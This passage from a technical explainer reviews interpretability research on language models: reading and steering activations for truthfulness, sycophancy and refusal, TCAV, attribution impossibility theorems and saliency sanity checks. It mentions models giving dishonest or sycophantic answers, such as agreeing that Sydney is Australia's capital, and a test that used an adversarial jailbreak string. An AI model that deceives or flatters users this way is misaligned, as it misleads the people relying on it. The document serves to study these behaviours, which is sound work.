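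They concluded that the models have "a consistent internal concept of truthfulness". Directions from three different sources worked about equally well, which they took as a sign that all three had found the same concept. Reading beat standard scoring by up to 28 points when averaged over the three models, so they inferred that the models often held the right answer internally but gave a different one. They attributed the low standard scores largely to dishonesty, meaning that a model asserts what it does not believe.

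This inference assumes that standard scoring records what a model asserts. But the probability of an answer also depends on its wording and on how often people write such things, so a model can find a popular myth likely as text without exactly endorsing it. The template raises another difficulty, because it prompts the model to consider truthfulness, just as the heuristic does. The fairest comparison is therefore between reading activations and asking for a rating, and the result depends on the model:

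| Llama-2 chat model | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

At each model's best reading score, asking a better question accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total improvement in the largest model and nearly four-fifths in the middle one. In the smallest model, almost all of the improvement comes from reading activations.

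The inference also assumes that the direction tracks truth rather than something that tends to accompany correct answers in all three sets of examples. Researchers have since tested whether such directions also track truth in other kinds of statement, with mixed results.

An appendix to the paper contains a test close to the Sydney case. Zou and colleagues added a random opinion to the prompt, in the form "I think the answer is..., but I'm curious to hear what you think". They report that this affected representation reading less than it affected asking the model directly. For TruthfulQA, though, the result depended on which token was read. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reading accuracy at the last token fell from 53.9% to 37.9%, a proportionally larger drop than for asking, from 32.2% to 27.3%. At the middle token of "truthfulness", it fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%. The user's opinion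 could therefore also skew a readout of whether the model represents Sydney as wrong, if the researcher takes it from the wrong token.

### Other ways to find a direction

If all the examples are labeled, a researcher can skip principal component analysis and subtract the mean of one class from the mean of the other. The true answers in the example above average (4, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 0). This difference lies on the same line as the reading vector, but it also has a definite sign and a length that shows how far apart the two groups are. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, found seven studies that compared ways of calculating a direction, and the difference of means did best in six. Probes came next, and principal component analysis tended to do worse.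 They caution that unbiased comparisons are scarce, but principal component analysis, the default in the founding paper, was probably not the best choice.

A probe learns its direction by training. In the common version, logistic regression, it multiplies the activation by a list of weights $\theta$ and converts the result into a probability:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot h}}$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The weights that best separate two groups may not point in the direction in which the groups differ, so a direction that is excellent for reading a concept can be poor for steering the model. For example, suppose the first number in an activation is the concept plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1),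 although the concept affects only the first number. Adding (1, −1) to an activation would also change the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to decide where to intervene. They trained one on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. The method then shifts only the top-scoring heads, each time the model generates a token:

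$$h' = h + \alpha \sigma \theta$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the truthful direction for that head, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Scaling by $\sigma$ gives a bigger push to heads whose activations normally vary more. For $\theta$, they tried both the probe's weights and the difference of means. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

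Li and colleagues were more careful in their claims than Zou and colleagues. They say that TruthfulQA covers only one aspect of truth, the avoidance of common human misconceptions. A second probe trained at right angles to the first still beat chance, so even this narrow kind of truth didn't lie along a single direction. They also point out that a model can score perfectly on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" every time, so they measured how informative the answers were too. The gains on three other benchmarks were smaller than on TruthfulQA.

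Contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, uses the difference of means but builds its contrast pairs more tightly. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. For sycophancy, a question could give the user's opinion about Sydney and offer (A) agreement and (B) correction. The vector is the average difference in activations at the answer letter:

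$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\, c^+,\, c^-) \in D} \big[ a(p, c^+) - a(p, c^-) \big]$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $p$ is the question, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the two letters. Because only one token differs, most other influences cancel out. The letter itself does not cancel unless the behaviour is sometimes (A) and sometimes (B), so the order has to vary.

Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separated by letter, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, this separation emerged abruptly at layer 10. They tried steering at every layer and kept the one with the largest effect, layer 13 in that model. They then added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea if the sycophancy vector was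 added, and explained the need for a balanced diet if it was subtracted.

Sparse autoencoders turn the search around, because the researcher doesn't choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction for feature $k$, $f_k$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $f_k$ are zero for any given activation. After training, the researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and can then use its direction for reading or steering.

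Sparse autoencoders need far more data than the other methods, and they may not produce a feature for the concept a researcher wants, such as honesty. Wehner and colleagues also cite evidence that the texts on which a feature is active don't always predict the effect of increasing it. The comparisons they review give conflicting results on how well these features steer a model. On the AxBench benchmark, sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means but better than probes and methods such as principal component analysis.

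### Changing the activations

The simplest way to control a model is to add a multiple of a vector $r$ to its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

In the earlier example, the difference of means is (3, 0). A new activation of (2, 5) reads as false because its first number is below the midpoint of 2.5. Adding the difference with $\alpha = 1$ moves the activation to (5, 5), which reads as true, and leaves the second number unchanged. The same addition moves an activation of (4, 1), which already reads as true, to (7, 1), well beyond any of the original examples. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of the method, since the same vector is added however much of the behaviour is already present.

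Zou and colleagues also use a sign-dependent version, which pushes an activation further in whichever direction it already points:

$$h' = h + \text{sign}(h \cdot v)\, v$$

They devised this version for harmful requests. Adding a "harmful" vector every time would make every request look harmful, whereas this version is meant to exaggerate the model's own judgement. They tested it on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, with prompts that included an automatically generated string designed to defeat its safety training. The model's refusals of harmful requests rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless requests it followed fell from 98% to 92%. Plain addition did almost as well, with the model refusing 81% of harmful requests and following 92% of harmless ones.

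As written, the formula switches direction where the dot product is zero. The activation (2, 5) has a dot product of 6 with (3, 0), so it would move toward true, to (5, 5), even though it is classified as false. To switch at the midpoint instead, a researcher would have to subtract the midpoint from the activation before taking the dot product.

Projection removes a direction instead of strengthening it:

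$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

For (2, 5), the dot product is 6 and the squared length of (3, 0) is 9, so the formula subtracts two-thirds of (3, 0) and leaves (0, 5). The formula sets the first number of every activation to 0, so nobody can read the concept along this line. However, 0 is further below the midpoint of 2.5 than 2 was, so later layers might process the result as strongly false rather than undecided. To get a neutral value, a researcher could add back 2.5 along the first axis, giving (2.5, 5).

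All of these operations use the same vector for every prompt, whereas Zou and colleagues compute contrast vectors separately for each prompt. For the Sydney question, they would run the model once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", subtract the activations, and add part of the difference while the model answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they added a quarter of the difference at each of eight layers. A change at an early layer alters the activations at all later layers, so they work from earlier layers to later ones and recompute the difference at each layer they edit. This takes more than three times as much computation as an ordinary answer.

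Low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA, moves that cost into training. It keeps the model's weights fixed and attaches adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. A weight matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it has only 64,000 to train. The training target for each activation is the original activation plus a shift:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert h_{\text{adapted}} - (h_{\text{original}} + \alpha v_c + \beta v_r) \big\rVert$$

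where $v_c$ is the contrast vector for that example and $v_r$ is an optional reading vector. If the original activation is (2, 5), the contrast vector is (3, 0), $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0, training pulls the adapted activation towards (5, 5). Zou and colleagues trained for only 40 to 80 steps on ordinary instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA. Once the adapters are merged into the weights, the model runs at its normal speed.

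They compared these methods by standard TruthfulQA scoring, along with a variant of activation addition, an earlier technique that takes its vector from a single pair of prompts:

| Control method | Llama-2 chat, 7 billion | Llama-2 chat, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition (variant) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
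| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

Being able to read a concept clearly did not make it easy to steer in the smaller model. The fixed reading vector raised that model's score by only about 3 points, although reading could find far more correct answers in its activations.

### Four kinds of test

Zou and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their four kinds of test support different conclusions. Correlation tests show only that a direction predicts the concept. Manipulation tests strengthen or suppress activity along the direction, which gives evidence of some causal effect. Termination tests remove that activity to see whether it is necessary, and recovery tests remove the whole concept and then restore the activity to see whether it is sufficient.

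They ran three of these tests on a single concept, how pleasant a situation is, using the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. For correlation, they tested whether each direction could be used to identify the better of two situations. For manipulation, they cut 250 descriptions off halfway, had the model continue them while they shifted its activations one way or the other along the direction, and used a separate program to judge which continuation was more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out of the activations and measured accuracy again.

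Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction for reading and would have been chosen on the correlation test alone, but pushing along that direction changed the continuations little or not at all. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that worked well for both reading and steering. Removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, so the model could evidently classify the situations without it. The difference of means performed best overall.

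For most of the other concepts in the paper, including honesty, Zou and colleagues relied on correlation and manipulation. Their honesty vector separated prompts that told the model to be honest from prompts that told it to lie with over 90% accuracy, and adding or subtracting the vector could make a model tell the truth or lie about the world's highest mountain. These results support the claim that the direction influences honesty, but they don't show that the model uses it when it agrees or disagrees with a user without being told to.

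A manipulation result is also easier to interpret when compared with the effect of a random vector of similar size, a comparison Zou and colleagues made in their work on memorised text. An unmodified Llama-2 model completed 89.3% of famous quotations word for word. With random vectors it completed 85.4% or 87.4%, and with the memorisation directions subtracted it completed 47.6% or 37.9%. Most of the drop therefore came from the chosen directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

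Few researchers have focused on such checks. Wehner and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers on representation engineering, over 100 of them from the preceding year. Of the 87 published by the end of August 2024, 60 mainly proposed improvements to the methods, 22 applied them to a problem, and 3 evaluated them. Most experiments used models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, and only one team had worked on a leading company's proprietary model. Wehner and colleagues could not determine from the published comparisons which prompt format works best, which token to read, or whether changing weights is more effective than changing activations.

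## What mathematical results allow and rule out

Some limits on both methods follow from algebra alone, as does a close link between them. Steering a model by a small enough amount and computing a saliency score reduce to the same calculation.

### Steering as saliency along a direction

Let $F(h)$ be the Yes-over-No gap for the Sydney prompt, as a function of the activation $h$ at one layer. For a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$,

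$$F(h + \alpha v) \approx F(h) + \alpha\, \nabla F(h) \cdot v$$

where $\nabla F(h)$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the numbers in the activation. If the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2) and $v$ is the truth direction (3, 0), the dot product is −1.5, so adding a tenth of the vector should lower the gap by about 0.15. Gradient times input multiplies the same kind of gradient by a token's embedding. Here a concept's direction takes the place of the embedding, and the result is a score for the concept instead of a word.

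Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built a method on this quantity six years before representation engineering had a name. To find out whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras, they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. They then compute

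$$S(x) = \nabla z_{\text{zebra}}(h) \cdot v_{\text{stripes}}$$

for each zebra picture $x$, where $z_{\text{zebra}}$ is the zebra logit and $h$ is the picture's activation. The final score, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. *α-TCAV* (2026) reads a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral and near 0 as mostly negative. Any random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. *CEBaB* (2022) adapts the method to text classifiers and keeps the size of $S$ as well as its sign.

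Any error in the concept vector carries over to the TCAV score. In the earlier example of a probe with weights (1, −1), the concept affected only the first number in the activation, and the probe used the second to cancel noise. Suppose the output depends only on the second number, so its gradient is (0, 1). The model then does not use the concept, and the true concept direction, (1, 0), correctly gives a sensitivity of 0. The probe's weights instead give a sensitivity of −1 for every input, so the TCAV score is 0, which a researcher would read as a strong negative influence. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found this kind of error in image networks and concluded that the usual classifier-based vectors can produce arbitrary scores.

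### When the push is too large

The approximation treats the gradient as constant along the whole push. For a push $\delta$, the full expression is

$$F(h + \delta) - F(h) = \nabla F(h) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$, the Hessian, records how fast the gradient itself changes. Doubling the push doubles the first term but quadruples the second. In an invented case where a push of size $t$ changes the gap by $2t - t^2/2$, the gradient predicts $2t$. At $t = 0.1$ the prediction is 0.2 and the true change is 0.195. At $t = 2$ the prediction is twice the true change, and at $t = 4$ the gradient predicts a rise of 8 when nothing changes at all.

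Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied this error in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one component's activation with the one it has on a different prompt. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate the result. Their reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first, which would be 0.025, 0.5 and 1 for the three pushes above. At a score near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

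Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) finds that the later layers also dominate the curvature in steering. A researcher therefore can't tell from the steered layer alone whether a push counts as small.

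*AtP* (2024) describes two situations in which the gradient misses a real effect. In one, attention is almost entirely on one position, so a slight change does nothing although a larger one would, much as with the two redundant sentences about Sydney. In the other, large positive and negative effects cancel. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) avoids the gradient estimate by taking a full step along the concept vector and rerunning the later layers, which is very close to steering. Steering measures the effect of a definite change and TCAV estimates it, which is roughly how deleting a word differs from gradient times input.

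The gradient also varies from prompt to prompt, so *First-Order Steering* (2026), which uses the approximation to turn trained adapters into steering vectors, has to pick the vectors that fit best on average over a sample of activations. Such a vector may fit the Sydney prompt well or badly.

### The impossibility theorem for saliency scores

Suppose two models each take a single input $x$, currently at 1, and the reference is 0. Model A outputs $x$. Model B's output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires scores to add up to the change in output from the reference, so the input gets a score of 1 in both models. But raising $x$ slightly increases A's output and decreases B's, so the score alone is not enough to predict the direction of the change.

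Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem extends to every method that is complete and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

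The theorem also rests on assumptions about the inputs and the models. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the reference must put some weight outside the range of values the user is asking about. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, a requirement that neural networks of moderate size easily meet. Model B shows why this requirement matters, because its steep early rise makes up for its later fall.

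Under these assumptions, a user tries to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". The user may apply any rule at all to the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues then show that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second hypothesis is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignored the model and rejected the first hypothesis 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. This is random guessing in the paper's sense, and no rule based on complete and linear scores can make the sum exceed 1.

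The theorem limits the conclusions that a user may draw from the scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but that isn't quite right, since integrated gradients satisfies both requirements.

Under the worst-case standard, a rule that gave the right answer for 99% of models and the wrong one for the rest would count as no better than guessing, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, they proved that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the actual slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients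 came close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

None of those networks was a language model, and applying the theorem to text takes some care. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover what would happen if the user had left out "I think". Completeness can still mislead in such cases, as when integrated gradients and Shapley values gave a score of 0.5 to a sentence whose removal changed nothing. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can't represent even very simple functions when a group of features is correlated. It also proves that scores for whole groups can, which is some reason to score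 phrases such as "capital of Australia" rather than their individual words.

The theorem doesn't rule out one narrow use of the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, because it doesn't depend on a distant reference. For larger changes, they recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, enough runs will answer the question as reliably as the user likes. In their example, the question is whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect real sensitivity over 90% of the time and never produce a false positive. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing every word of a long document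 this way is impractical. The Sydney question is easy to answer directly, though, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with the opinion removed, reversed or attributed to someone else.

### Logits that change while the answers do not

A separate problem concerns the number that a saliency score explains. Contrastive explanations rest on the fact that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. That amount can be any function $g(x)$ of the input:

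$$\frac{e^{z_i + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_i}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit $z_i$ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla z_i + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude that a single logit's gradient may carry no information about how the model chooses between outputs.

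For example, suppose the logit for "Yes" is $2x$ and the logit for "No" is $x$. The gradient for "Yes" is 2, so $x$ seems to favour agreement. Adding $-3x$ to both logits gives $-x$ and $-2x$, and the gradient for "Yes" becomes −1. The gap between the logits is still $x$, so both models give the same answer to every question. This change is easy to make in a transformer, where the last step multiplies the final activation $h$ by a table with one row of numbers per token. Adding the same vector $u$ to every row adds $u \cdot h$ to every logit. Training depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it does little to favour one version over another.

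Gradients of log-probabilities don't have this problem. Since

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

and the probabilities add up to 1, the shift adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and subtracts it again in the second. It also cancels from any difference between two logits, including the Yes-over-No gap and the contrastive scores of Yin and Neubig. TCAV as Kim and colleagues define it uses a single logit and is exposed, but a researcher can repair it by using a log-probability instead.

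Srinivas and Fleuret also give a weaker argument against log-probability gradients. Adding a small, high-frequency ripple to the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct class, can change the gradient enormously. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(100{,}000\,x)$ shifts the loss by at most 0.001 but the gradient by up to 100. A trained model is unlikely to be that jagged everywhere. But they point out that when a model is very confident, the true gradient of the loss is close to zero, so even mild noise from training can overwhelm it.

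Logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is odd if they could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also encode what typical examples of each class look like, information the network doesn't need to choose between classes. They trained image networks to strengthen or weaken that information. Strengthening it made the gradients better at picking out unimportant pixels but lowered accuracy by about six points. These gradients were also better than a standard network's own gradients at identifying which pixels the standard network could do without. A map can evidently do well on this test because it reflects the structure of images in general, rather than how a particular network reached its decision.

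### Many vectors with the same effect

Representation engineering has a similar problem, because different vectors can have the same effect on the output. Suppose that the later layers simply add two activation numbers, so that the output is $h_1 + h_2$. Adding the vector (1, 0) raises the output by 1, and so does adding (0, 1), even though the two vectors are perpendicular. Their difference, (1, −1), has no effect on the output, so a researcher can add any multiple of it to either vector without changing the result. For example, (1, 0) + 5(1, −1) = (6, −5), which also raises the output by 1.

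Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. Let $J$ be the table of gradients of every logit with respect to every number in the activation. For a small push, steering with $v$ changes the logits by about $\alpha J v$. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, meaning that $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

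and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. A single such $v_0$ gives infinitely many equivalent vectors, so a vector's success in changing behaviour can't establish that it is the direction the model uses for the concept.

The algebra is correct, but it applies to a real model only under two conditions. First, the vector must have no effect on any prompt, because Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalence as identical outputs on all prompts. The table $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on the Sydney question may have an effect on another. Second, there must be a direction that the later layers ignore. The shape of the table doesn't guarantee one, because models have many more tokens than activation numbers. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that one exists from the activations of 200 prompts, which in Llama varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But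 later layers may still respond to a direction along which activations rarely vary, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown otherwise. Also, if they took one activation per prompt, the 200 activations could vary along at most 199 dimensions, whatever the model.

The experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector came from 50 contrast pairs and had a random perpendicular vector added to it, and separate classifiers scored the resulting text. Differences were measured with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread, and values under 0.2 were treated as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Vectors from principal component analysis also gave scores close to those from the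 difference of means, even for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions.

A perpendicular vector can still change the output, however. In the example above, (0, 1) is perpendicular to (1, 0), and adding it doubles the effect. The paper's logit measurements suggest that something similar happened in Qwen. Steering towards formality moved Qwen's logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that this second shift was smaller than the difference between steering with $v$ and steering with a random vector, by a ratio of about 0.7. That ratio would be expected from geometry alone, because two unrelated vectors of the same length lie about 1.41 times that length apart. If the logits were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 1.41, or 0.71. The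 ratios in Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so the steering vector had more influence there than a typical direction.

So the outputs changed even though the trait scores barely did. In another test, on familiar kinds of prompts, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers. The experiments support the claim that many different vectors can make a model sound about equally formal, which is weaker than the abstract's claim of "behaviorally indistinguishable interventions."

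Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering works, and they call the limitation "representational, not functional". A developer who wants fewer sycophantic answers can therefore use any vector that achieves this without side effects, but claiming that the vector is the model's representation of sycophancy requires other evidence.

### States that no prompt can produce

Steering also produces activations that, with probability 1, no prompt can produce, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*.

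A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the possible prompts can be listed one by one. Each prompt produces a single activation at a given layer and position, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. If prompts could produce only the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a random push from 0.2 would have no real chance of landing exactly on 0.5 or 0.9.

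Researchers compute a steering vector from the model's own activations, so it isn't random. With one prompt on each side of the contrast, the vector is the difference between two activations, and adding it to one gives the other exactly. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts on each side. They treat the distance between the steered activation and a given prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct one setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero, so the two activations differ for almost all settings. They also show that if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

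The proof assumes that the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, that its initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and that training takes a finite number of steps. It doesn't cover quantisation, the rounding of numbers to save memory, which could in principle make two activations coincide. A test on a model quantised to 4 bits still found a clear gap between activations.

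Mishra and colleagues tested the result on three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, using one vector for refusal and one for a persona. They ran an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one matches the recorded activation. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token for every steered one. When they made it choose the nearest token anyway, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. They also tried prompts containing up to 64 examples of steered answers. With enough examples, these prompts produced similar behaviour, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so the model seems to have reached that behaviour through a different internal process.

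If adding an honesty vector makes the model correct the user about Sydney, the later layers can turn that altered state into a correction. This doesn't show that the model enters any such state when it corrects a user on its own, or that the state's absence explains the original "Yes", because "controllability does not imply prompt-reachability", as the paper puts it.

An exact match is a very strict standard, though. The theorem applies even to a push of one billionth, which would leave the model's behaviour practically unchanged because later layers respond smoothly. A steered state is therefore not misleading just because no prompt can produce it exactly. Whether it misleads depends on how large the push is compared with natural variation, a question Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. Much of saliency would also fail the exact-match standard. Integrated gradients, for example,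 runs the model on embeddings partway between zero and a real token, which no prompt contains.

### What further assumptions can restore

All of these results depend on the assumption that the user knows little about the model. For a linear model, complete and linear scores describe the behaviour correctly, so the impossibility result no longer applies. Knowing only that the model's output can't change too fast doesn't make those scores reliable, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out, although it does make repeated runs reliable. Someone who uses a saliency map to find suspicious words and then tests them by changing the prompt isn't relying on the inference that the theorem rules out.

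Steering vectors may become identifiable in the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention three assumptions that could add structure: the underlying concepts vary independently, only a few are active at once, or a direction keeps its role across different kinds of text. They did not test whether any of these makes it possible to recover a unique vector. Sparse autoencoders build in the second assumption, but it may not hold for the model.

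Natural activations can supply some of the missing information. In the model that outputs $h_1 + h_2$, suppose true and false statements differ only in $h_1$. Steering alone can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), but recorded activations can. Combined with the steering results, they show that truth affects the output through $h_1$. Activation patching inserts a natural activation that the model produced on another prompt, such as one in which the user names Canberra. The inserted activation is therefore reachable, but its combination with the rest of the Sydney prompt may not be, so patching reduces the problem of artificial states without removing it.

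## What the methods report when there is nothing to find

The algebra shows how a score or a direction could mislead, but not how often it does. Researchers can check this with a null test, in which they run a method where there is nothing to find and see whether it still reports something.

Suppose a saliency map of the Sydney prompt shades "Sydney" and "capital" darkest. A researcher then replaces all the model's weights with random numbers, which erases everything it learned in training, including facts about Australia and a tendency to agree with users. If a new map still shades the same words darkest, it can't be explaining anything the model learned.

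A changed map proves much less, because a method that assigned scores at random would also produce a new map every time and pass. Sarpong and Commey therefore call such tests necessary but not sufficient for treating a score as an explanation.

### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed the best-known null tests. They used only image classifiers: Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

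One of the tests randomises the model's weights and compares the new map with the original after each change. The cascading version starts with the layer nearest the output and works back towards the input until no learned weights remain, which takes 17 steps in Inception. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

The other test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7. Adebayo and colleagues train a new network until it gives the shuffled label for over 95% of the training pictures. It can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They point out that if a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses,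 the map would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used several measures of similarity between maps. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The paper computed it with and without the signs of the scores. It also used the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of light and dark, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

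Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. Their maps did not change however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Shuffling the labels did change the guided backpropagation maps, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

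In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Both methods multiply gradients by the input, which explains the split. For example, an image might have four pixels with brightness (0, 0, 9, 8), where the zeros are black background. Random gradients of (0.3, −0.7, 0.5, −0.4) give the products (0, 0, 4.5, −3.2), and different random gradients of (−0.2, 0.6, −0.5, 0.6) give (0, 0, −4.5, 4.8). The signs flip, but both maps show the two bright pixels against an empty background, so both look like the object in the picture.

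Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation. This may be because edges stand out in the gradient even when a network's weights are random. In a one-layer network with random weights, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform patch, so the gradient is the same there, but it changes at an edge because the pattern of active units changes. A viewer may take the outline of a bird in the map as the reason for the label "bird", although any photograph of a bird has that outline.

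Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as evidence against saliency maps in general. It supports their criticism of guided backpropagation, but the plain gradient, one of the oldest methods, passed its tests.

### How far the task and the measure decide the result

If an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a good saliency map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network that responds to anything will also respond to the digit, because the image contains nothing else, so the two networks' maps could be alike and both be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and built tasks where the right maps ought to differ.

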